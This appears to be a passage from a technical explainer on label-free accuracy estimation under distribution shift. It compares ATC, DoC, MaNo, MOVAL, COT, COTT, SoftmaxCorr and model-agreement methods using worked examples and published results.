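Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples with confidence above a threshold, instead of using average confidence. It sets the threshold so that the share of labelled source examples above it equals the model's source accuracy.

Suppose a classifier has these confidences on ten source images, of which it gets seven right, and on ten unlabelled target images:

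| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Target confidence | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Source accuracy is 70%, so the threshold must leave seven source images above it. Any value between 0.75 and 0.84 works, for example 0.80. Five target images have confidence above 0.80, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%. The other two methods give quite different answers from the same numbers:

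| Method | Calculation | Estimate | Exact if, on the target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | mean of the target row | 77% | overconfidence and underconfidence cancel |
| DoC | 70% − (84.5% − 77.3%) | 63% | the model is as overconfident as on the source data |
| ATC | 5 of 10 above 0.80 | 50% | confident errors are as common as unsure correct answers |

The seven source images above the threshold are not the seven that the model got right. Image 3 is a confident error, and image 8 is a correct answer below the threshold, so the two offset each other. The same bookkeeping on the target data gives the exact error of ATC:

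$$\text{estimate} - \text{accuracy} = P(\text{above threshold, wrong}) - P(\text{below threshold, correct})$$

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* compared the three methods in 2022 after temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen using labelled source data. These are some of its mean absolute errors, in percentage points, for a DenseNet. Here, ATC measures confidence by entropy.

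| Target data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic shifts | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic shifts | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Living-17, new subpopulations | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

Living-17 groups ImageNet classes into 17 broad ones. Its hard version tests the model on kinds of animal missing from each group's training images, and even ATC's accuracy estimates are off by more than 11 points on this test.

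Calibration on source data helped a lot in these tests, cutting the error of average confidence from 18.1 points to 6.0 on the natural ImageNet shifts. But Guillory and colleagues had found that average confidence did better without temperature scaling. Kivimäki and colleagues suspect that differences in the models' calibration explain the disagreement, though neither paper reports how well calibrated its models were.

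The choice of confidence measure can also change the ATC estimate. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues prove in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that ATC depends only on how a measure orders the predictions. With two classes, the largest probability, entropy and several other measures all give the same order and therefore the same estimate. With three classes, the orders can differ. For example, the predictions (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) have the same largest probability, but the second has lower entropy. Using the largest probability reduced ATC's error from 4.9 points to 2.5 on the synthetic ImageNet shifts but raised it from 0.8 to 2.2 on the natural shifts.

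### When the threshold carries over

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple two-class model with two features. One feature always identifies the class, like a shadow on the lung that every pneumonia patient has. The other is a misleading cue, like a mark from a portable scanner that usually goes with pneumonia. The classifier uses both, so its accuracy changes when the cue agrees with the class more or less often in the target data. Given enough data, ATC predicts the new accuracy exactly.

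This is because all the errors occur among patients for whom the cue is misleading. Within this group, the threshold is set so that confident errors are as common as unsure correct answers. Changing the size of the group scales both numbers equally, so they still cancel. If the shadow becomes fainter in the target data, the balance within the group can change, and ATC can then overestimate accuracy.

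ATC is not always the best of the three. Kivimäki and colleagues compared them on simulated covariate shifts, using seven classifiers that were not neural networks and batches of 500 predictions. When the true boundary was straight, the average errors after calibration were 1.3 points for average confidence, 1.6 for DoC and 4.9 for ATC. With a circular boundary, they were 4.2, 4.3 and 12.6. The error of average confidence correlated almost perfectly with calibration error on the target data (0.98 and 0.99).

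Average confidence is hard to improve on when a classifier stays calibrated under the shift. Image networks usually don't, and ATC does better on them. Without target labels, a practitioner can't check whether the classifier is still calibrated.

### MaNo: correcting confidence without labels

MaNo, short for "matrix norm", is also meant to correct confidence rather than add diversity, but it uses no source data. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues introduced it in *MANO* (2024). One of them, Weijian Deng, had proposed the nuclear norm score a year earlier.

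Their argument is that, in the last layer, the size of a class's logit, ignoring its sign, is proportional to the distance between the image's features and a boundary for that class. The low-density separation assumption is that good boundaries run through regions with few examples. If it holds, images far from the boundaries are usually classified correctly, so large logits across a dataset suggest high accuracy. They would no longer do so if the model's predictions collapsed, with most images confidently assigned to a few classes.

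MaNo has three steps:

1. Measure how confident the model is on the whole dataset, using the softmax probabilities pᵢⱼ:

$$\Phi = -\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{ij}$$

2. If Φ is above 5, keep the softmax probabilities. If it is 5 or lower, replace the exponential eᶻ in softmax with the first terms of its series, 1 + z + z²/2, and divide each row by its sum as before.
3. Take the L4 norm of the resulting matrix Q, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

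$$\text{MaNo} = \left(\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}^{4}\right)^{1/4}$$

The truncated series limits the effect of errors in the logits. If a logit should be 4 but the network outputs 6, the exponential grows from 55 to 403, while the truncated series grows from 13 to 25. The truncated series also loses some information when the logits are accurate, so MaNo keeps softmax for confident models.

The cut-off of 5 favours softmax for models with many classes. Φ is smallest, at log k, when every class has probability 1/k. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes this minimum is 6.9, so MaNo always uses softmax there, however unsure the model is. A two-class model would need a confidence of about 0.99995 on every image to pass 5. Xie and colleagues used the same cut-off in all their experiments and list the dependence on it as a limitation.

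The fourth power gives most of the weight to large entries, so confident rows raise the MaNo score. Xie and colleagues prove that the score falls as the average entropy of the rows rises (they use a generalised form called Tsallis entropy). MaNo is therefore a confidence measure, despite its name. It is closely related to the Frobenius norm, which uses squares instead of fourth powers.

In fixed-model tests on three residual networks, MaNo and the nuclear norm were nearly tied on synthetic shifts, but MaNo did much better on natural ones. The table gives each method's average R² with accuracy.

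| Target data | Average confidence | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (synthetic) | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | 0.437 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 0.768 | 0.730 | 0.854 |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 0.671 | 0.805 | 0.899 |
| RR1-WILDS (microscope images of cells) | 0.937 | 0.877 | 0.977 |

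This looks like strong evidence that diversity is unnecessary, but MaNo differs from the nuclear norm in two ways. It drops diversity, and it changes how the logits become probabilities. Xie and colleagues separated the two by giving the same new normalisation to every score, with a ResNet-18:

| Score | PACS, softmax | PACS, new normalisation | Office-Home, softmax | Office-Home, new normalisation |
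|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.594 | 0.574 | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.609 | 0.851 | 0.692 | 0.826 |
| L4 norm | 0.541 | 0.827 | 0.929 | 0.926 |

On PACS, the L4 norm's whole advantage comes from the normalisation. When both norms are given the same inputs, the nuclear norm is slightly ahead in both comparisons. On Office-Home, the L4 norm is ahead in both, which is better evidence for confidence alone. Two datasets and one network are too few to settle the question, but they show that a poor conversion of logits into probabilities can look like a failure of the nuclear norm.

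### Why these scores cannot separate A from B

Average confidence, average entropy, DoC, ATC and MaNo all give Matrix A the same value as Matrix B. Each score treats the rows separately, then adds up or counts the results, and ignores which column a probability is in. The row (0.1, 0.9) therefore contributes as much as (0.9, 0.1). Matrix B is Matrix A with the two entries swapped in half of the rows, so any score of this kind is the same for both.

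For example, the L4 norm of the unmodified probabilities is 0.757 for both matrices. With a threshold of 0.80, ATC estimates 100% accuracy for both, although B can't be more than 50% accurate on a balanced dataset. Source labels don't help, because they only change ATC's threshold or the amount that DoC subtracts, and these are the same for every column.

A defender of confidence can reply that real networks usually become less confident as they fail, so an exact swap like this is rare. ATC's success on many image datasets supports this reply. But ATC offers no protection if a network does collapse while staying confident.

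### Correcting each class separately

Confidence methods can distinguish A from B if they treat the columns differently. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, an open-source tool that does this to address class imbalance. A model trained on many healthy patients and few sick ones tends to be overconfident when it predicts the common class and underconfident when it predicts the rare one. Applying the same correction to both classes can make the average confidence right overall while leaving it wrong for each class.

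MOVAL groups the labelled validation images by predicted class and fits a separate correction to each group. The correction is a gap to subtract in its version of DoC, a threshold in its version of ATC, and a temperature in its version of temperature scaling. Suppose a model's average confidence on source images is 0.9 in each predicted class, but it is right on 60% of the images it puts in the first class and 95% of those it puts in the second. Class-specific DoC then estimates an accuracy of 77.5% for Matrix A and 60% for Matrix B.

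This correction still does not measure diversity. It depends on how reliable predictions of each class were on source data, so an even spread does not in itself raise the estimate. If the model put every image in the second class with the same confidence, the estimate would be 95%, higher than for the evenly spread predictions in A.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on 197 target datasets. Of these, 190 were corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with classifiers trained on data in which the commonest class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The other seven were collections of skin-lesion photographs from institutions that had not supplied the training data. Mean absolute errors in estimated accuracy fell for every method:

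| Method | One correction for all classes | One correction per class |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 7.33 | 7.06 |
| DoC | 10.40 | 9.76 |
| ATC | 4.38 | 3.50 |
| ATC after temperature scaling | 4.45 | 2.93 |

The gains were larger for the F1 score, which falls when a model misses examples of a class or wrongly assigns examples to it. The average error in estimating this score fell from 21.25 points to 13.95. In segmentation of three-dimensional medical scans, where the model classifies every pixel and most pixels are background, the error fell from 15.41 points to 4.69.

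An ensemble that averages three methods estimated accuracy with an average error of 3.09 points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. Li and colleagues chose different methods for different tasks and metrics, so the comparison in the table is the cleaner test of class-specific correction. They compared only confidence methods and left COT, which also uses an expected class mix, for future work.

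In one test, where the target data contained only the two rarest CIFAR-10 classes, class-specific correction cut the error in the accuracy estimate from 27.0 points to 21.7. An estimate with an error that large is still of little use to someone deciding whether to deploy a model.

### What has to stay the same

Every correction learned on source data relies on some relation between confidence and correctness surviving the shift, and no method can succeed under every kind of shift. Li and colleagues say that for MOVAL, the labels must keep their meaning, and the target patients should come from a similar population with similar patterns of disease. Similar class proportions also help. They consider a new scanner or imaging protocol the safest case. Where the relation between confidence and correctness may have changed, they recommend labelling a small target sample to check the estimate and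 recalibrate if necessary.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related problem, in which a model outputs a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one at a specified rate for every class. A model can meet that rate on average and still miss it for some classes. If inputs and labels can shift together without restriction, the correct thresholds for each class can be found from a labelled target sample but not from unlabelled data. The paper therefore recommends that anyone deploying a model first state which kind of shift they expect.

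ATC, DoC and MOVAL use labelled source data, while the nuclear norm, raw average confidence and MaNo need only the model's outputs on the target data. A hospital that buys a classifier without its validation data can therefore compute the nuclear norm but not ATC. DoC starts from each model's source accuracy, which can rank models well without any target data. If DoC ranks models better than the nuclear norm in a test, the reason may be the source labels rather than confidence.

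## The view that predictions should match an expected class mix

An even spread of predictions is a good sign only if the true classes are evenly spread too. If one in ten X-rays at a hospital shows pneumonia, a classifier that splits its predictions evenly between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" must be wrong on at least 40% of them. In *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023) therefore compare the predicted classes with the class mix expected in the target data, and treat a mismatch as a sign of error.

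With πⱼ again as the share of images that the model assigns to class j, and rⱼ as the share that truly belongs there, the mismatch is

$$1-\sum_{j=1}^{k}\min(\pi_j, r_j) = \frac12\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lvert \pi_j - r_j\rvert$$

This extends the limit on accuracy for balanced classes to any class mix. The error rate can't be lower than the mismatch, though it can be much higher.

Lu and colleagues call this mismatch "pseudo-label shift" and measured it on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The larger the mismatch, the further average confidence was from the true accuracy. They have no theory that explains this relationship, but if it is general, a correction based on the mismatch would be largest where confidence is most misleading.

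### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. Suppose two bakeries each bake 10 loaves, and two cafés each need 10. Delivery costs per loaf are:

| | To café 1 | To café 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From bakery 1 | 1 | 2 |
| From bakery 2 | 2 | 6 |

Café 1 is cheaper for both bakeries to supply, but it needs only 10 loaves. If bakery 1 supplies café 1, bakery 2 must supply café 2, and the total cost is 70. If they swap, the total is 40. Because the cafés' needs are fixed, bakery 1 supplies its more expensive café in the cheapest plan.

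In general, let μᵢ be the amount available at source i, νⱼ the amount needed at destination j, and cᵢⱼ the cost of moving one unit between them. A transport plan T lists how much goes from each source to each destination. The lowest possible cost is

$$W = \min_{T\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,c_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j T_{ij}=\mu_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}=\nu_j$$

When the costs are distances, W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, also known as the earth mover's distance.

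### COT: confidence minus a penalty

Confidence optimal transport (COT) matches the rows of the prediction matrix, one per image, to a set of labels in the expected proportions. With n images and n labels, the optimal plan gives each image exactly one label.

The cost of giving label y to a row p is the largest gap between p and a vector with 1 in position y and 0 elsewhere. The gap in position y is 1 − p_y. The other gaps are the probabilities of the other classes, which add up to 1 − p_y, so none of them can be larger and the cost is 1 − p_y. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, had introduced the method a few months earlier with a different distance, half the sum of all the gaps, which also equals 1 − p_y.

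COT's estimate of the error rate is the average cost of the cheapest plan:

$$\widehat{\text{err}}_{COT} = \min_{y_1,\dots,y_n}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-p_{i,y_i}\right)$$

where the labels y₁, …, yₙ must have the expected proportions. No row can cost less than 1 minus its largest probability, so the estimated error is at least 1 minus average confidence. If the predicted classes already have the expected proportions, every row can take its own predicted class and the two are equal. Otherwise, some rows must take a less likely class:

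$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_{COT} = \text{average confidence} - \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_j p_{ij}-p_{i,y_i}\right)}_{\text{penalty for mismatch}}$$

With an expected mix of 50/50, matrix A has no mismatch, so COT estimates an accuracy of 0.9. In matrix B, COT must assign two of the four rows to the second class, which has a probability of 0.1, so its estimate is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.5. The estimate for matrix C is also 0.5 because both classes have that probability in every row.

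Unlike average confidence, COT has a safeguard against overconfidence. When COT assigns an input to a class other than the predicted one, the model's probability for that class is at most 0.5, so the input counts as an error of at least 0.5. The share of inputs reassigned this way is at least the mismatch between the predicted and expected class mixes. Lu and colleagues conclude that COT's estimated error is at least half the mismatch, however overconfident the model is. If a model gives 0.999 to the same class on every image of a balanced two-class dataset, average confidence estimates 99.9% accuracy and COT estimates 50%. The safeguard is weaker if the expected mix is wrong.

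When every prediction is fully certain, COT's accuracy estimate is 1 minus the mismatch, the highest accuracy that the predicted proportions allow. COT correctly orders the two models that the nuclear norm, IM and average confidence all ranked wrongly. It gives 0.75 to the fully confident model that puts three quarters of a balanced dataset in one class, and 0.80 to the calibrated model with the pattern of matrix D.

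But COT, like the nuclear norm, doesn't detect confident errors that are spread across the classes in the expected proportions. The penalty is then zero, and COT equals average confidence. For this reason, Lu and colleagues first calibrate the model on source data.

The penalty can also be a mistake when the expected mix is exactly right. Suppose 70% of patients are healthy and a classifier can't tell the patients apart, so it outputs (0.7, 0.3) for everyone. It is calibrated, and it is right 70% of the time because it always predicts "healthy". COT must give 30% of the patients the other label, so it estimates the accuracy as 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. An unsure classifier does best by always choosing the more likely class, so its predictions need not follow the true proportions. Lu and colleagues reply that in practice, estimates of error are too low far more often than too high. That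 is a fair defence of the penalty for overconfident image networks, but not for a well-calibrated model, whose average confidence needs no penalty.

### Class transport distance

Deng and colleagues also tested the mismatch without confidence. They used class transport distance, which replaces each row with a vector that has 1 for the predicted class and 0 elsewhere, then computes the optimal transport distance from these vectors to the expected mix. Moving an image to a different class counts as 1 and leaving it where it is counts as 0, so the distance is the smallest fraction of images that must move to match the expected mix. This equals the mismatch formula with the expected mix in place of the true one.

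Lower distances should mean higher accuracy. With a 50/50 mix, A has a distance of 0 and B a distance of 0.5. C's distance depends on how the software breaks ties. This measure tracked accuracy on the CUB-200 bird dataset much better than class entropy did. It uses only the predicted classes, so a confident prediction counts no more than a barely decided one.

COT's estimated error can exceed the error implied by average confidence by at most the class transport distance, because moving an image from its predicted class to another adds at most 1 to its transport cost. For B, the implied error is 0.1 and the distance is 0.5, so COT's estimate can be at most 0.6. It is 0.5.

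### COTT: counting the expensive matches

COT averages the costs, and Lu and colleagues found that this often makes the estimated error too low. Even when a model does very badly on a dataset, many images have costs near zero, which pulls the average down. Their costs are low because the model is confident and the expected mix includes enough of the class it predicts. The costs also have a long tail, so a few extreme values can shift the average.

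Their remedy, COT with thresholding (COTT), borrows the idea behind ATC:

1. Match the model's predictions on labelled source data to the source class mix, and record the cost of each match.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of costs at or above t equals the model's error rate on those data.
3. Match the target predictions to the expected mix. The share of costs at or above t is the estimated error.

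An image with a transport cost of 0.4 adds 0.4 of an error to COT's total, but a whole error to COTT's if the threshold is 0.2.

If the predictions have the expected proportions on both source and target data, every image takes its predicted class and costs 1 minus its confidence. COTT then gives the same answer as ATC. The two differ only when there is a mismatch, as the example matrices show with a 50/50 mix and a cost threshold of 0.20, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.80:

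| Matrix | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: confident and even | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| B: confident, one class | 90% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| C: unsure on every image | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

COTT shares ATC's strengths but also its coarseness. Every row of C has a transport cost of 0.5, so all the images fall on the same side of the threshold and the accuracy estimate is 0%, although guessing would get half of them right.

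### The original experiments

Lu and colleagues first tested COT in early 2023 on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, they reported a mean absolute error of 1.8 percentage points for COT, 4.6 for ATC and 9.2 for average confidence, averaged over three networks. But COT needed more images than ATC. It worked best with at least ten images per class and did worse with only one or two, probably because a small sample can differ from the expected mix by chance.

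The later paper added COTT, natural shifts and text. Lu and colleagues trained each network three times and applied temperature scaling before every method. These are some of the mean absolute errors, in percentage points:

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC (entropy) | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, synthetic shifts | 9.10 | 3.37 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| CIFAR-100, synthetic shifts | 10.83 | 6.63 | 2.09 | 2.59 |
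| ImageNet, synthetic shifts | 10.34 | 3.41 | 3.24 | 1.42 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.50 | 2.60 | 3.88 | 2.41 |
| Nonliving-26, new subpopulations | 31.37 | 16.56 | 17.80 | 10.46 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour tissue) | 9.44 | 7.73 | 7.27 | 5.71 |
| RxRx1 (microscope images of cells) | 5.21 | 6.86 | 3.25 | 5.82 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 1.54 | 2.30 | 1.23 | 4.68 |

COT beat average confidence in all 17 of the paper's comparisons, and COTT beat COT in 14 of them. COTT's lead over ATC on the synthetic ImageNet shifts is smaller than it looks, because ATC's error was only 1.59 points when it used the largest probability instead of entropy. The results on new subpopulations also call for some caution, because the paper gives identical errors on the Entity-13 and Living-17 datasets for seven of the eight methods, which looks like a copying mistake. The Nonliving-26 results do not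 have this problem.

COT and COTT improved on ATC most where ATC's estimates were least accurate. On some versions of Nonliving-26, ATC estimated an error rate of about 10% when the true rate was close to 100%. COT and COTT avoided such severe underestimates.

These tests suited COT, though, because the CIFAR, ImageNet and Nonliving-26 datasets have the same class mix in the source and target data. COT assumes this match, while average confidence and ATC do not use the class mix. In the WILDS datasets (the last three in the table), the class mix can change, and no method was consistently the most accurate. Lu and colleagues attribute COTT's overestimate of the error on CivilComments to such a change.

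### SoftmaxCorr: comparing whole patterns

COT compares each image with a label. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, instead summarise the predictions in a table with one row and one column per class, which they call the class-class correlation matrix:

$$M = \frac{1}{n}P^{\top}P,\qquad M_{ab}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ia}\,p_{ib}$$

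An entry off the diagonal is large when the model often divides its probability between two classes. A diagonal entry is large when the model often gives one class a high probability. All the entries add up to 1, so more confusion between classes means smaller diagonal entries. For the three example matrices,

$$M_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.41&0.09\\0.09&0.41\end{pmatrix}\quad M_B=\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.09\\0.09&0.01\end{pmatrix}\quad M_C=\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

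A perfect classifier would have zeros off the diagonal and the true class proportions on it. The reference matrix R therefore has the expected mix on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. SoftmaxCorr is the cosine similarity between M and R, which is 1 when the two tables are proportional to each other:

$$\text{SoftmaxCorr}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}M_{ab}R_{ab}}{\lVert M\rVert_F\,\lVert R\rVert_F}$$

With a 50/50 mix, the scores are about 0.98 for A and 0.71 for both B and C. B scores lower because its diagonal is uneven, and C because half of its total lies off the diagonal. More generally, if all the rows are identical and the expected mix is even, the score is 1/√k, whatever the rows contain. As with IM, the tie between B and C is correct on a balanced dataset, where both have 50% accuracy. But their score is 0.71, so SoftmaxCorr, unlike COT, does not estimate accuracy directly. Tu and colleagues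 designed it to rank models.

They also tried to measure the two components of SoftmaxCorr, certainty and diversity, separately. The certainty-only score summed the diagonal of M, and the diversity-only score measured the distance between that diagonal and the expected mix. For ranking models on DomainNet, Spearman's ρ was 0.740 for SoftmaxCorr, 0.412 for certainty and 0.139 for diversity. On CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set, the figures were 0.894, 0.881 and 0.766, so the full score ranked models only slightly better than certainty alone.

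However, the diversity-only score also depends on confidence, because the diagonal contains average squared probabilities, which shrink as a model's predictions become less confident. A and C both have even average predictions, but their diagonals are (0.41, 0.41) and (0.25, 0.25), at different distances from the expected (0.5, 0.5). The experiment is therefore better evidence that the full pattern works better than parts of it than that diversity alone is a poor guide.

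### Where the expected mix comes from

All these scores need an expected class mix, which can't be counted from the target data because they have no labels. Lu and colleagues use the source labels instead, assuming that the class proportions stay the same. A hospital that buys a classifier would not need the original patients' data to use COT, because the labels can be generated from a list of class proportions. COTT would still need labelled source data for its threshold.

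Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same choice for radar in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. Their detectors classify each echo as a target or as background clutter. On measured radar data, versions of COT and COTT that use the training labels as the expected mix outperformed the other label-free methods they tried. However, the assumption may not hold in radar, since the share of echoes that contain a target depends on how much traffic there is.

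Deng and colleagues instead assume an even mix, both for COT and for class transport distance. This makes no difference on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, because their source classes are balanced. On iWildCam's animal photographs, where some species are much rarer than others, an even mix and the source mix would give different scores. COT results on unbalanced data therefore depend on which version the researchers ran.

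Another option is to estimate the class mix from the unlabelled target data. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) lists two dominant approaches. The confusion matrix approach uses the classifier's error rates on source data. Suppose the classifier flags 90% of pneumonia cases and 20% of healthy patients in the source data, and 41% of all patients at the new hospital. If r is the share of these patients with pneumonia, then 0.9r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.41, so r is 30%. The expectation-maximisation approach starts from the source class proportions, adjusts each row of the prediction matrix to fit them, averages the adjusted rows to get new proportions, and repeats until the proportions stop changing.

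Both approaches assume label shift. If only the class proportions had changed, COT would hardly be needed, because the classifier would still be right on 90% of the pneumonia cases and 80% of the healthy patients. Its accuracy would be 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 80% = 83%.

If the assumption is false, using the estimated class mix can make COT miss the failure it should detect. In matrix B, every image receives the first label. If the classifier was right on 90% of each class in balanced source data, the confusion matrix equation gives the first class a share of 112.5%, and the nearest possible value is 100%. Expectation-maximisation also ends at 100%. With that as the expected mix, COT finds no mismatch and its estimate for B returns to 90%.

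*Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (2026) provides evidence of this weakness from a related task, using optimal transport to carry labels from one dataset to another. Three standard label-shift estimators achieved only 5 to 18% of the improvement that came from knowing the true target mix on single-cell data where the measurement process had changed, and 29 to 43% on Office-Home's everyday objects. Estimators based on transport did better, though the best one depended on the shift. Moving just 30% of the way from the source mix to the true target mix brought half of the improvement, so an estimate did not have to be exact to help.

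SoftmaxCorr estimates the expected class mix with a separate model instead of the classifier under test. Tu and colleagues run a large vision-language model, similar to CLIP, on the target images and average its predictions. Deng and colleagues do the same in their 2025 comparison. SoftmaxCorr therefore uses outside information that the nuclear norm and average confidence do not, and any advantage over them could come partly from this information.

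The vision-language model supplies only the class proportions. Tu and colleagues tested whether they could instead rank models by how often each one disagreed with the vision-language model. On ObjectNet, ρ was 0.021 for disagreement and 0.963 for SoftmaxCorr. SoftmaxCorr also remained predictive there with a less accurate vision-language model, and it improved when they supplied the true class proportions. However, a vision-language model can have its own class bias. *Bridging CLIP with DINO* found such a bias in CLIP on corrupted images, so the expected mix may be least reliable on the most damaged data.

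## The view that one model's outputs are not enough

Matrix B puts all four images in the first class, which is 100% accurate if they all belong there and 50% accurate if the classes are balanced. The matrix is the same in both cases, so any score computed from it alone is the same too. An estimate of 75% would be off by 25 points in both cases, and any other estimate would be off by more in at least one of them.

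This is an identification problem, because the data fit more than one answer and more rows like those in B would not settle which is correct. On the sceptical view, finding information that one model's outputs do not contain therefore matters more than choosing between confidence and diversity.

### Why every estimator needs an assumption

Garg and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that a classifier's target accuracy can remain uncertain even to a researcher who knows the exact source distribution, including its labels, and the exact distribution of the target images. This is far more than a practitioner knows. If the classifier can be any classifier, its target accuracy is identifiable if and only if the researcher's assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(y | x) for the target data.

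To see why, suppose that two versions of P(y | x), called P₁ and P₂, both fit. Take a classifier that predicts, for each image, the class whose probability under P₁ exceeds its probability under P₂ by the most. This classifier is more accurate if P₁ is true than if P₂ is true, and the data can't show which one is true. If only one version fits, it determines both the accuracy of any classifier and the best possible prediction for every image, so estimating the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is as hard as finding the best one.

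No single method therefore works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves, but a hospital example also works. In the source data, 10% of patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on 90% of their scans and on 10% of healthy patients' scans. A classifier that labels every scan with a shadow as pneumonia is 90% accurate. At a new hospital, half of the scans show a shadow.

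- Under label shift, pneumonia must have risen to 50% of patients, because 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The classifier is still 90% accurate.
- Under covariate shift, a shadow means pneumonia only half the time, as in the source data, while 98.8% of clear scans are healthy. The classifier is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 98.8% = 74% accurate.

The scans and the classifier's outputs are the same in both cases. Someone who knows which shift occurred can get the right answer by reweighting the source examples to match the target data. Under covariate shift, the source data must also include every kind of image in the target data, and a new scanner could easily produce images unlike any in the source data.

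The measures in the earlier sections each rely on an assumption of their own:

| Measures | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Average confidence, DoC, ATC, MaNo | The relation between confidence and correctness is known or survives the shift |
| Nuclear norm, IM | The true classes are fairly even, and a failing model becomes unsure or crowds its predictions into a few classes |
| COT, COTT, SoftmaxCorr | The expected class mix is close to the true one, and errors lower confidence or disturb the predicted mix |

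A good record on benchmarks doesn't remove the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) point out in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that anyone who trusts a method because it worked on past shifts is assuming that whatever made it work will hold for the next one. Still, the impossibility result covers every conceivable shift and classifier, and real ones may be much more regular.

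### Agreement between models

One such regularity concerns how groups of models fail together. Two models' agreement is the share of images on which they predict the same class, and it can be measured without labels. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), researchers were using agreement to select models about two decades ago. Researchers have since found that when two networks differ only in their random starting point or the order of their training data, their agreement on familiar data roughly equals their accuracy.

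Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, extended the idea to shifted data. They built on a finding by Miller and colleagues that, on many datasets, a plot of models' target accuracy against their source accuracy is close to a straight line. Nobody can draw that line without target labels. But Baek and colleagues found that when the line exists, the agreement of pairs of neural networks follows almost the same one:

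$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_T)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_S)+b \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_T)=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_S)+b$$

Φ⁻¹ stretches the scale near 0 and 1. Because a and b are the same in both equations, a user can fit the line to agreement and apply it to accuracy. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of source images and 70% of target images, and another pair agrees on 80% and 55%. Without the stretch, the line through these points has a slope of 1.5, so a model with 86% source accuracy should have a target accuracy of about 64%.

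A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the target data. It needs at least three models, because two models give only one equation for two unknown accuracies. The table shows how well a line fits in each case and the mean absolute error of the estimates, in percentage points.

| Target data | R² of accuracy line | R² of agreement line | ALine-D error | ATC error |
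|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (re-collected images) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.06 | 1.14 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 | 11.93 |
| iWildCam | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 | 12.12 |

Where the accuracy line is good, ALine-D and ATC have similar errors. The main advantage of agreement is that users can detect a poor line without labels and know not to trust the estimate, while the confidence methods have no comparable check. ALine-D also had lower error than ATC on the two datasets without a good line, though average confidence did slightly better than both on iWildCam, with an error of 4.46 points.

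Agreement does not solve the identification problem, because three networks that all produced matrix B would agree on every image whether they were right on all four or on only two. The method assumes that the models make partly different mistakes. The survey describes an experiment designed to break the link between agreement and accuracy. Researchers split a dataset by how blue its images were to change the frequency of rare features relative to dominant ones.

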